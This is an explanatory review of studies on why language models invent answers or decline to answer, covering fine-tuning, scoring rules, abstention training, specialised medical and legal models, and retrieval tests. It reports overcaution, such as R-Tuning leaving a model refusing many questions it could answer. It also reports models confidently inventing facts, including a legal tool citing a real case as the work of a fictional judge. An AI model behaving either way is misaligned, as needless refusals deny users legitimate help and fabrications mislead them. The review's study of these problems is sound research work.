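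The researchers also examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier word when it computes the next one. Learning new facts reduced its attention to the person's name at the point where the answer begins. That would help explain a guess like the Lisbon one. If a model makes little use of the name in "Which university did this person graduate from?", the rest of the question is enough for it to produce the name of a university, but not the right one.

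New facts lowered accuracy more on similarly worded questions with a different meaning than on differently worded questions with the same meaning. Across twelve exercises, such as working out whether a person's birth year was odd, accuracy fell by 26% on the exercise itself. It fell by 17% on questions with similar wording but another meaning, such as whether the year was even, and by only 7% on questions with the same meaning but quite different wording.

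Dang and colleagues found a remedy, KnownPatch, which puts a small number of known facts at the end of training. When these facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and attention to the names recovered. But KnownPatch addresses wrong answers to questions the model could once answer. In Pletenev and colleagues' runs, known facts did not restore refusals, although the team mixed those facts in with the new ones instead of saving them for the end.

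### Is it only forgetting?

Kaplan and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on new facts does harm, but they doubt that a learned habit of answering is the main reason. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. By that definition, the harm is a form of forgetting, in which new facts overwrite parts of old ones.

To test this, they taught a model the countries of invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. After 10,000 facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with the names and no more than 4 with the codes. If the model had simply learned to answer regardless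 of what it knew, its accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts with both.

Kaplan and colleagues use a simple picture of memory to explain why the names do more damage than the codes. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan changes by *ηaρ*, where *η* is the size of the training step, *a* is how strongly the step favours Greece, and *ρ* is the overlap between the model's internal representations of Bergadena and Milan. A code overlaps less with Milan, so learning a fact about it changes the scores for Milan less. The measured overlap with real cities was 0.71 for the names and 0.45 for the codes, a much smaller difference than the difference in damage. Kaplan and colleagues say their formula predicts only which facts will do more harm, not how much.

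This is good evidence about why models forget, but weaker evidence against the second view, because the model could answer all the test questions before. A model that had learned never to decline would still place Milan in Italy if its memory of Milan was undamaged. The model that learned a million codes may therefore have completely lost the ability to say "I don't know" without this test showing it.

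Their remedy, self-distillation, holds a model close to an earlier copy of itself. First, they train the model for one pass on 8,000 known facts, so that it learns the question-and-answer format. They freeze a copy at that point, called the teacher. The model then continues training on those facts together with 8,000 unknown ones, and tries to minimise

loss on the given answer + *λ* × distance from the teacher's probabilities,

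with *λ* = 1. The distance, known as KL divergence, is zero when the model and the teacher assign the same probabilities to every possible next token. The first term makes the new answer more likely. The second limits how far the rest of the probabilities can move, so the model can learn where an unfamiliar town is without also shifting its beliefs about similar towns. Only the likeliest tokens seem to matter. In a smaller test, holding the teacher's top 76 tokens in place worked about as well as using all of them, and holding 76 random ones didn't help.

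The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on old facts, measured on questions left out of training, peaked at about 93% before the model began to learn the new facts.

| Method | Old facts right | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| LoRA, best version | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Training the attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

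Self-distillation cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all of the new ones. Training only the attention layers preserved slightly more of the old facts, but the model learned almost nothing new. Self-distillation gave similar protection in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions in which facts are incidental, caused a smaller drop of 7.4 points from the peak, which self-distillation reduced to 1.7.

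A Minecraft model trained this way would be more likely to remember that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers. The method would not help it with a question about his sister's breakfast, because no earlier version of the model knew the answer. Kaplan and colleagues report only accuracy, so a model that declined to say where Milan is would score the same as one that put it in Greece. Their results show that the method restores accuracy, but not whether it helps a model abstain when it does not know the answer.

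Keeping a model close to a frozen teacher may not preserve its refusals. Kaplan and colleagues froze the teacher after training it on 8,000 questions, all of which had answers. Pletenev and colleagues' model stopped refusing after training on eleven examples, ten of them familiar, though over ten passes. If the teacher no longer refuses when it is frozen, a model that stays close to it has no refusals to recover. Freezing the teacher before any fine-tuning might keep more of them, but when Kaplan and colleagues tried this, the model learned new facts more slowly and did worse on old ones than with any later teacher. A teacher that had first learned to decline questions outside the corpus might pass that on too, but they did not try one.

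## The view that abstention depends on training and scoring, not on breadth

Pletenev and colleagues' model stopped refusing after ten examples, none of which rewarded a refusal. People who hold the third view would expect this, because they think a model says "I don't know" about as often as its training and testing have made that reply worthwhile, whether it learned from one diary or the whole web.

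Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model to a student in an exam, where a blank answer earns nothing but a guess might be right. A model that names a random date as someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions it outscores a model that answers "I don't know". The researchers examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for that answer. The tenth, WildBench, may still score it below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so models keep guessing.

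This argument doesn't depend on the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also covers models that search for their answers. If the search finds nothing conclusive, a guess still can't score worse than declining to answer.

### A threshold for answering

The 2025 paper proposes penalizing wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. This is Terven and colleagues' rule with every score divided by 1 − *t*, so a model should still answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model with a 50% chance of being right can expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 and should decline. With a 90% chance, it can expect 0.6 and should answer. (The paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) When *t* is 0, wrong answers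 lose nothing, so a model should answer if it has any chance of being right.

The rule gives a model a reason to decline, but the model still needs some idea of its own chance of being right. The corpus also matters, because it affects how many wrong answers the model is prone to give. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model that has had only its first stage of training will invent answers at least about as often as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The web repeats famous people's birthdays many times, but a diary seldom repeats where its author dined, so a model trained from scratch on the diary should be especially prone to inventing answers about those dinners. The bound is loose for small training sets, so it suggests this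 about a single diary but doesn't prove it. On the third view, later training decides whether the model gives those invented answers or declines.

### What models do when they know the score

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of them, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt said that only right answers earned credit, so the model should guess if unsure, it declined 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. The model's weights, and therefore its knowledge, were the same both times. About nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so most of its earlier refusals had been sensible.

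They also tested four leading models in February 2026. The table shows how each one did without a stated rule. The shares are worked out from the published scores, so they may be off by a point or two. The last two columns give the average score when a wrong answer loses 1 point (*t* = 0.5), first when the model wasn't told how abstentions would count and then when it was.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
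|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every model scored higher when the prompt stated the scoring rule. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero even though the prompt stated the penalty, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models have replaced all four and may behave differently.

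The same experiment shows why a developer might hesitate to fix this. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if the answers differed. Without a stated rule, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%, which would lower its position on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

These experiments change what a model is told, but the third view is also about what it is trained on. In an early phase of their work, Terven and colleagues compared two rewards. One gave nothing for either a wrong answer or declining, and the other penalised wrong answers. They trained three models with each reward and tested them on two sets of questions. The penalty improved the average score in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, but in five of them the better model still scored below zero. The scoring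 changed how readily the models guessed, but it didn't make them good at telling which answers to hold back.

### Teaching a model to decline

R-Tuning, an early method by Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses ordinary supervised training. The builder first asks the model a set of questions, then trains it to say it is sure on those it got right and unsure on those it got wrong. Testers can count "unsure" as abstaining.

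This works well on questions like those in the training set, but it can make a model far too cautious on others. An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B with R-Tuning on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and compared it with their own method, FiSCoRe. The table shows the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.

| Questions | Original model | R-Tuning | FiSCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel (used in training) | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
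| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

An and Xu's other scores imply that, on TriviaQA, R-Tuning made the model decline at least half of the questions it used to get right and about three quarters of those it used to get wrong. With FiSCoRe, the model declined far fewer of the questions it used to get right, but only about half of those it used to get wrong.

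FiSCoRe uses reinforcement learning. The model gives ten answers to each question and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure", and a program groups the answers by meaning. An answer in a group of five or more earns a reward if the model marked it "sure", and any other answer earns one if the model marked it "unsure". A separate reward for accuracy discourages the model from settling on one wrong answer.

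Agreement among a narrow model's answers is an unreliable sign of knowledge. Lisbon is the answer to 120 of the 300 diary questions, so the diary model would guess Lisbon about four times in ten, and FiSCoRe would train it to say "unsure". If Lisbon were the answer to 180 of the questions, about six of the ten answers would agree, and the same reward would train the model to label its guess "sure".

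In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward a model both for declining and for explaining what is missing. In one of their examples, the model must find the value of *x*² + *y*, but *y* is never defined. On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" scores 0.3 points, a correct explanation adds 0.7, and anything else scores 0. On answerable questions, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and "I don't know" scores −1. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on worked examples, then used these rewards to train it on a set of questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

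| Version | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

The rewards largely determined how the model behaved. Removing the penalty for needless refusals made it more cautious with every kind of question. Leaving out the unanswerable questions gave the best accuracy and almost eliminated refusals. Prompting produced some of the effect without any training. With five worked examples in its prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions, but also 23.2% of the answerable ones.

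However, "answerable" here means that the question has an answer, not that the model has learned it. If the model hasn't learned the answer to a sound question, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses 1, so guessing scores better. Abstain-R1 therefore learns mainly to detect faulty questions. The question of where the diarist's sister married is sound and has a true answer, so a model would learn to decline it only if the builder had labelled such questions unanswerable.

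Narrow models that no longer decline questions present a further difficulty. The reinforcement learning in these studies compares several replies to the same question and favours those that score above the group. Suppose a model gives eight answers, two of them right, under Terven and colleagues' rule. A right answer earns 1 − *t* and the other seven average 1/7 − *t*, so the right answer is ahead by 6/7 whatever *t* is. As Terven and colleagues note, the penalty cancels out unless at least one reply is "I don't know". If a model has stopped refusing, its builder would probably have to restore some refusals with supervised examples before a penalty could teach it to abstain.

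### Models that reason before they answer

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by rewarding correct final answers. According to the third view, this should make them decline to answer less often. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers several reasons for declining, including missing information and false premises. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites its finding that adding reasoning reduces abstention.

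Liang and colleagues drew most of their test from AbstentionBench. On their test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 declined 52.2% of the unanswerable questions and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, declined 58.4%. The gap was wider on another test, Abstain-QA, where R1 declined 9.1% and V3 31.2%. R1 was slightly more accurate than V3 on the answerable questions in both tests, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked it higher.

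Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with reasoning, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models declined less often. They suggest that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. The third view can explain the GPT-5.2 result if OpenAI gave the model some credit for declining during training, but the experiment doesn't show whether OpenAI did so.

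### Whether the habit carries over

Developers who train a model to decline can use only a sample of the questions people will ask. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, tested what happens outside that sample. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, which supplies a long document and asks about a particular time. For example, Anna Karina divorced in 1965 and had no husband from 1966 to 1967, so the right reply to a question about her husband in those years is "No Answer". They then tested the models on other kinds of questions, including SQuAD 2.0, where the model again has to notice when a passage lacks the answer.

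The table shows the results on SQuAD, which included 1,531 unanswerable questions. The training used the easier half of TimeQA.

| Model and training | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no extra training | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| 1.5B, supervised | 1,052 | 665 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| 7B, no extra training | 193 | 19 |
| 7B, supervised | 1,062 | 330 |

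Supervised training helped the larger model a good deal on SQuAD, but it also led to 311 more needless refusals. The smaller model, which had already been refusing very often, made fewer refusals after training, both correct and needless. The two models ended with nearly the same number of correct refusals, so they may have learned a general rate of refusal from TimeQA as well as some skill at refusing correctly. The benefit was smaller on tests less like TimeQA. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the larger model went from 17 correct refusals to 42, out of about 240.

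Reinforcement learning almost eliminated refusals on SQuAD, leaving only one when the model was trained on the harder half of TimeQA. But on the easier half of TimeQA, the same method made the model decline correctly more often than supervised training did, so a builder who tested only there would have seen an improvement.

The rewards are a likely explanation. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, an exactly right answer earned 2, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Only 12.4% of the easier questions were unanswerable. A model that couldn't tell which ones those were would earn 0.124 points per question by declining everything and 2 × 0.876 × *r* by answering everything, where *r* is the share of answerable questions it gets right. Answering everything therefore scores higher once *r* passes about 7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, *r* would have to pass 50%. Partial credit for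 nearly right answers lowers both thresholds. Zhou and colleagues found that the model largely ignored the option to decline with the original mixture, and declined everything when half the questions were unanswerable.

A model taught to decline one kind of unanswerable question about a corpus may still make up answers to another. Suppose a builder trains a model to decline questions about dinners that the diary skips, and holds some of those questions back as a test. The model may do well on the test and still invent a wedding for the diarist's sister. R-Tuning led to the opposite error, with the model refusing general questions it could answer, but the builder can't assume that their own model will also err on the side of caution. They would have to test each kind of question separately. Thakur and colleagues ran one such test of abstention-tuned models on the Minecraft wiki.

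Training a separate checker instead of the model doesn't remove the problem either. In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues trained a checker on TriviaQA to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show. Compared with the model's own adjusted confidence, the checker let through more answers to new TriviaQA questions (30.9% of questions instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). But on a different question set, NQ-Open, 43.0% of the answers it let through were wrong, and its average score was slightly below zero.

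### Whether breadth helps a model notice what is new

The main objection to the third view is that a model has to recognise that a question is unfamiliar before it can decline to answer, and broad reading may help with that. A general model has seen the names of most notable painters, so an unfamiliar name is some evidence that the painter is obscure or invented. It is much weaker evidence for a model trained only on the diary, which has never seen the names of most real painters.

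Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions to test how familiarity affects general models. Some concerned artworks and research papers that do not exist, and others used the same wording to ask about real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to make up answers about the real ones. The researchers suggest that a real item usually leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess but too few to make it correct.

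Breadth may therefore help with questions about things that don't exist but hurt with questions about things the model has only partly learned. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) similarly argues in favour of small models that one with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Like Karpathy's forecast, this assumes that the model without the knowledge has learned to decline.

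Tests of model size give mixed results. In Fan and colleagues' main test, which asks for detailed answers with citations, larger models made fewer unsupported claims. The rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures count errors among the claims a model makes, so a model could lower its rate by knowing more, without becoming more willing to decline.

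On Liang and colleagues' own test, the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5 declined rose with model size, from 9.4% with 3 billion weights to 47.2% with 7 billion and 56.9% with 32 billion. On SelfAware, another set of unanswerable questions, the share fell with size, from 82.3% to 71.2% and then 62.7%. Zhou and colleagues' results on SQuAD suggest that a small model may decline more unanswerable questions partly because it declines more questions overall. Before any extra training, their 1.5B model declined far more of the unanswerable questions than the 7B one, but it also declined 1,047 answerable questions, compared with 19 for the larger model.

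Model size is a poor proxy for breadth because models in the same family usually share much of their training text, whatever their size. A fair test would compare two models of the same size with the same training in when to decline, one pretrained on a single corpus and the other on the web.

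## Do specialised models invent more than the general models they came from?

The closest thing to that fair test is comparing a general model with a specialised version, which developers make by training the general model further in a field such as medicine or law. Specialised models are only loosely narrow, because nobody could list everything "medicine" contains and they keep much of what the general model learned from the web. But a specialised model starts as the general one and stays the same size, so a difference between them should come from what the developers did afterwards.

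### Testing with terms that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on some or all of 62,411 invented but plausible terms and names. None of these terms and names refers to anything real, so a reply that describes one as real can be marked as a confabulation without looking up the right answer.

To make a term, their program took a real one from a medical, scientific or legal source and replaced half of its words with words from other terms or blends of two words. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To make the name of an event or a creative work, it joined a common pattern to a distinctive phrase from another name, as in "Battle for Wagner".

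The researchers then searched for each candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, using four styles of capitalisation. They found 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates at least once and removed those, along with some others to avoid overusing the same patterns. A term can exist without appearing in Dolma, so they checked 2,260 of the remaining candidates with a web search. The search flagged 104 as real, and leaving these out barely changed the results.

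Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as abstaining or not. Jung and Gonen told it to count replies such as "I don't know", a request for more context, or an objection to the question as abstaining. Every other reply counts as an invention. On a sample of 120 replies, the model agreed with the human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

That rule gives full credit for premise denials. They happen to be true here, but a model that denied everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score. Abstentions can also contain inventions. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found false claims about related things in 11 of them. Asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", one model said it wasn't a widely known accident, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that also never happened.

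### Does it exist, and what does it mean?

Six widely used general models answered questions about the whole set. They treated a thing as real 16.2% of the time on average when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant or referred to.

Jung and Gonen attribute this to what the question assumes. "Is this a real term?" can be answered "no", but "What does this term mean?" assumes that the term has a meaning, so a model has to reject the question to answer honestly. A definition presumably follows such questions in most of the text a model learns from, so a model would be likely to produce one.

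The wording of the question made a large difference for Gemma 3 12B, a general model from Google. In a subset of 1,060 made-up terms, it accepted 33.3% as real when asked directly, but explained 87.3% when asked for their meaning. It therefore explained at least 54% of the terms even though it didn't accept them as real when asked directly. The model had some sign that these terms were suspect but didn't use it when asked for their meaning. This fits the third view, that whether a model declines depends on more than what it can recognise.

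The assumption in the question can't be the whole explanation, though. "When did this term originate?" also assumes that the term exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B invented an answer to such questions only 0.9% of the time, compared with 14.3% for questions about existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place narrows the range of plausible answers, whereas a meaning can be almost anything. They also count replies such as "it is not something that was released at a certain point" as abstentions, even though these treat the thing as real, so the rates for dates and places may be too low.

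### Three pairs of models

Jung and Gonen asked specialised models and their general counterparts about 1,102 invented medical terms or 725 invented legal ones. The table gives the share of replies that were made up, averaged over questions about existence, meaning, date and place.

| Field | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
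| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

Two of the three specialised models invented more than the general model, as the second view would predict, and the third invented far less.

All of these questions concern gaps inside the specialist's own subject. "Urodynamic carotid stenosis" combines real medical words, and "reversion nullius" sounds like law. They resemble the question about copper horse armor more than the one about Colin Kaepernick, so the results don't show how BioMistral would handle a question about football. A specialised model may be able to work out a sensible meaning for some of the terms. A doctor would probably take "levamisole dermatitis" to mean skin inflammation linked to the drug levamisole, but a model that confidently gave this reading would be marked as inventing.

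Made-up terms are a reasonable stand-in for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on made-up items correlated more strongly with the rate on rare items (0.78) than with the rate on common ones (0.31). The rates on made-up and rare items can still differ. Fan and colleagues found that models invented more about obscure real things than about imaginary ones.

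### How well matched are the pairs?

The models in each pair have the same number of weights and answered the same questions, and the same judge graded their answers. But all of them had chat training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and, sometimes, to decline to answer. Google made both Gemma 3 and MedGemma, while outside teams built BioMistral and SaulLM on Mistral. Nobody held the chat training fixed while changing only the specialist text.

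Results for other general models suggest that this matters a lot. The pairs use version 0.1 of Mistral 7B, but Jung and Gonen also ran version 0.3, another general model of the same size, on the full set. It invented in 42% of its replies about the same legal terms, compared with 64% for version 0.1. On the medical terms, its results work out at about 40%, compared with 67%. An ordinary update lowered the rate by 22 to 27 points, while specialising in law raised it by 26 and specialising in medicine raised it by 9. The update may have involved more than chat training, but it did not specialise the model in a subject.

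MedGemma's result looks less impressive next to other general models. Gemma 3 4B explained or accepted nearly everything, so almost any change in its behaviour would have lowered its rate of invention. Google's earlier general model, Gemma 2 9B, invented in about 15% of its replies on the same mix of medical terms, though it is also twice the size.

The comparison also leaves out how often the specialised models decline questions about common, real things. Jung and Gonen ran this check on eight other models, and found that those most willing to decline questions about made-up things also tended to decline more questions about real ones. So MedGemma may have become better at spotting false medical terms, or it may just decline more often.

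The split is therefore weak evidence about specialist text. The third view is consistent with it, since different chat training could raise or lower the rate, but would be equally consistent with the opposite result. Testing that view would require giving the same chat training to a general model and a specialised one.

### What medical training changed

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a closer pair of models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already had its chat training, and UltraMedical is a version of it fine-tuned on medical data. In one test of picking the right definition of a medical term from five options, the general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

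In a second test, the two models had to classify terms in patients' notes by whether they were jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand. Half of the terms were, so guessing would score 50%. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%. Of the 368 terms that only the medical model got wrong, all but one were ordinary terms that it labelled as jargon. The 197 terms that only the general model got wrong were nearly all jargon that it missed. In both tests, the medical model was also more overconfident, and when its stated probabilities were high, its accuracy was well below them.

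Keng and Sun then measured how much each internal part of the two models contributed to their answers. Largely the same parts carried the useful information in both, but the medical model relied more heavily on a few that favoured the answer "jargon". Adjusting how much each part counted, without retraining the model, closed the gap. This suggests that medical training changed the model's bias towards an answer more than its knowledge. Neither test let the model decline to answer, so the results show overconfidence but don't show that it became less willing to abstain.

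A broader comparison also favours general models, but its general and specialised models are much less closely matched. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), the median rate of answers free of medical errors and unsupported claims was 76.6% for seven general models and 51.3% for four medical ones. The general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its day, so we can't attribute the gap to specialisation alone.

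### One company's documentation

Software documentation is much closer to a bounded corpus than medicine is. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library the model had probably not seen before.

About 80% of the model's answers were right on test questions very similar to the training ones. But they were nearly twice as long as the reference answers, and 38% of all replies were correct but included unneeded detail. When asked whether users could fine-tune Lamini's models on their own data, it correctly said yes, then added general remarks about computing costs. Porwal and colleagues attribute the additions to the original model's training. The additions are therefore leakage, but not necessarily inventions, because the grading category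 included relevant additions to a correct answer.

The researchers also tested whether the model had learned 39 names of functions and settings in the library. For 23 of them, such as "add_data", the name suggests its purpose. The model could describe 20 of these, but only 3 of the 16 with less revealing names, such as "test_cache". When asked to supply the names it could describe from their descriptions, it recalled 9 of the 20 and none of the 3. The reported 0% recall of new, uncommon names is therefore based on only three names, although the model had already failed to describe the other 13.

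The model had just supplied nine names, but when the researchers offered each right name among similar invented ones, it picked correctly for only one of the nine. Much of its apparent knowledge was probably guesswork based on the wording. It also answered that the Lamini library could process audio and video, but according to the reference answer, the library wasn't designed to process video directly.

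Porwal and colleagues didn't put the same questions to the original Llama 2, so their experiment can't show whether fine-tuning made the model invent more. They also didn't count refusals, though Pletenev and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that fine-tuning would have removed most of them.

### Legal research tools

Companies have also sold specialised products that search a legal library for each question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for one of them, Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to it and two Thomson Reuters products in spring 2024. They counted a response as false if it contained an error or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the product declined to answer or gave no sources.

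Lexis+ AI gave false answers to 17% of the questions and incomplete ones to 18%. For Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, the figures were 33% and 25%. The third product, Ask Practical Law AI, searched a smaller library that held only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. It gave incomplete answers 62% of the time and false answers about as often as Lexis+ AI.

The general model GPT-4 gave false answers more often than any of the three. However, Magesh and colleagues ran it without any documents and told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discouraged abstention. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of retrieval and instructions, and it can't isolate specialisation, particularly as Westlaw's tool itself appeared to run on GPT-4. (How retrieved passages affect refusal is a question of its own.)

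The legal products could also fail when asked about things that don't exist. When asked about notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense, but the answer was false.

These figures are now out of date. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three newer legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and ChatGPT with web search on 200 US legal questions. On the questions they answered, the legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources.

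Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent, so this test doesn't update the 2024 figures for LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the published results may favour products that did well. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters has since had experienced attorneys review its newer CoCounsel Legal on 50 tasks, but Alexander works for the company and the tasks come from its own benchmark.

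Vals AI also recorded when a product reported that it couldn't find the right documents. Midpage and ChatGPT each did so eight times and Alexi twice. ChatGPT often reported that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law and then answered from its own knowledge, which earned it partial credit.

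## Does text retrieved from one corpus lead a model to decline or to guess?

A search program returns the closest passages it can find, even when the corpus has nothing on the question. If the corpus doesn't cover copper horse armor, for example, a model asked about it receives a list of other kinds of horse armor. The list may make it clear that copper is missing, or it may supply numbers for a plausible guess.

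Thakur and colleagues built DeclineCraft to measure whether retrieved text leads a model to decline or to guess. They asked the same models the same questions with and without passages from the Minecraft wiki, which is close to comparing a general model with a narrow one made from it by retrieval.

### How the Minecraft test works

The frozen wiki has 2,642 pages, which the researchers cut into 11,612 passages. The unanswerable questions come from 170 pages that the wiki's editors created later, between April 2025 and September 2026.

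A language model wrote the answerable and unanswerable questions in the same way. It read three random passages from the old wiki and described a player in some situation, such as charging a horse's leap over a fence gate. A search then found related passages, in the old wiki for answerable questions and in the new pages for unanswerable ones. The model chose a fact from one of those passages and wrote a question about it. In the horse example, the question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. Another model checked each question against the old wiki, and the researchers reviewed the unanswerable ones by hand. The final set had 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones.

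A model might have learned about the new items during training, so Thakur and colleagues also had models answer the 300 questions from memory. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, though its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. It was probably guessing from older rules of the game, for example that a copper tool accepts the same enchantments as an iron one. No other model scored higher, so the check gave no sign that any of them had read the new pages.

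### What one search changed

The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 40 set-ups. With retrieval, each model received the five passages that best matched the question. In another version, the model could rate those passages inadequate and trigger up to two more rounds of searching. The table gives averages over the 40 set-ups.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
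|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: admitted lacking the answer | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search more than tripled the correct abstention rate. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so caution alone does not explain the change. The rise in correct abstention was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 set-ups, and none showed a significant fall.

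Retrieved passages didn't always help with the question about copper horse armor. Llama 3.3 70B made up a value when answering from memory but abstained when given passages. Qwen3 32B was also given passages, but it answered that the item didn't exist and gave the figure for golden horse armor instead.

Some of the improvement may come from the instructions, because the experiment kept the weights and questions the same but changed the wording of the refusal. Without retrieval, the prompt told models to refuse by writing "I do not know the answer". With retrieval, they had to write "The provided context does not contain the answer", which can be true even if the model could answer correctly without the passages. The prompt called for this sentence if the passages "or your own knowledge" lacked the answer, which could lead a model to refuse when only one of them did.

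### More searching and more text

Letting the models search again significantly reduced correct abstentions in 30 of the 40 set-ups and significantly increased them in none. On this test of 1,000 questions, the extra searches added roughly 6 right answers but eliminated 30 correct abstentions.

One case shows how retrieved text can lead a model to guess. A question asked for the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature the game's developers added after the wiki's cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B invented three types when answering from memory, but correctly declined to answer after one search. After further searches, it found the page on an older creature, the Magma Cube, and replied that this was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'".

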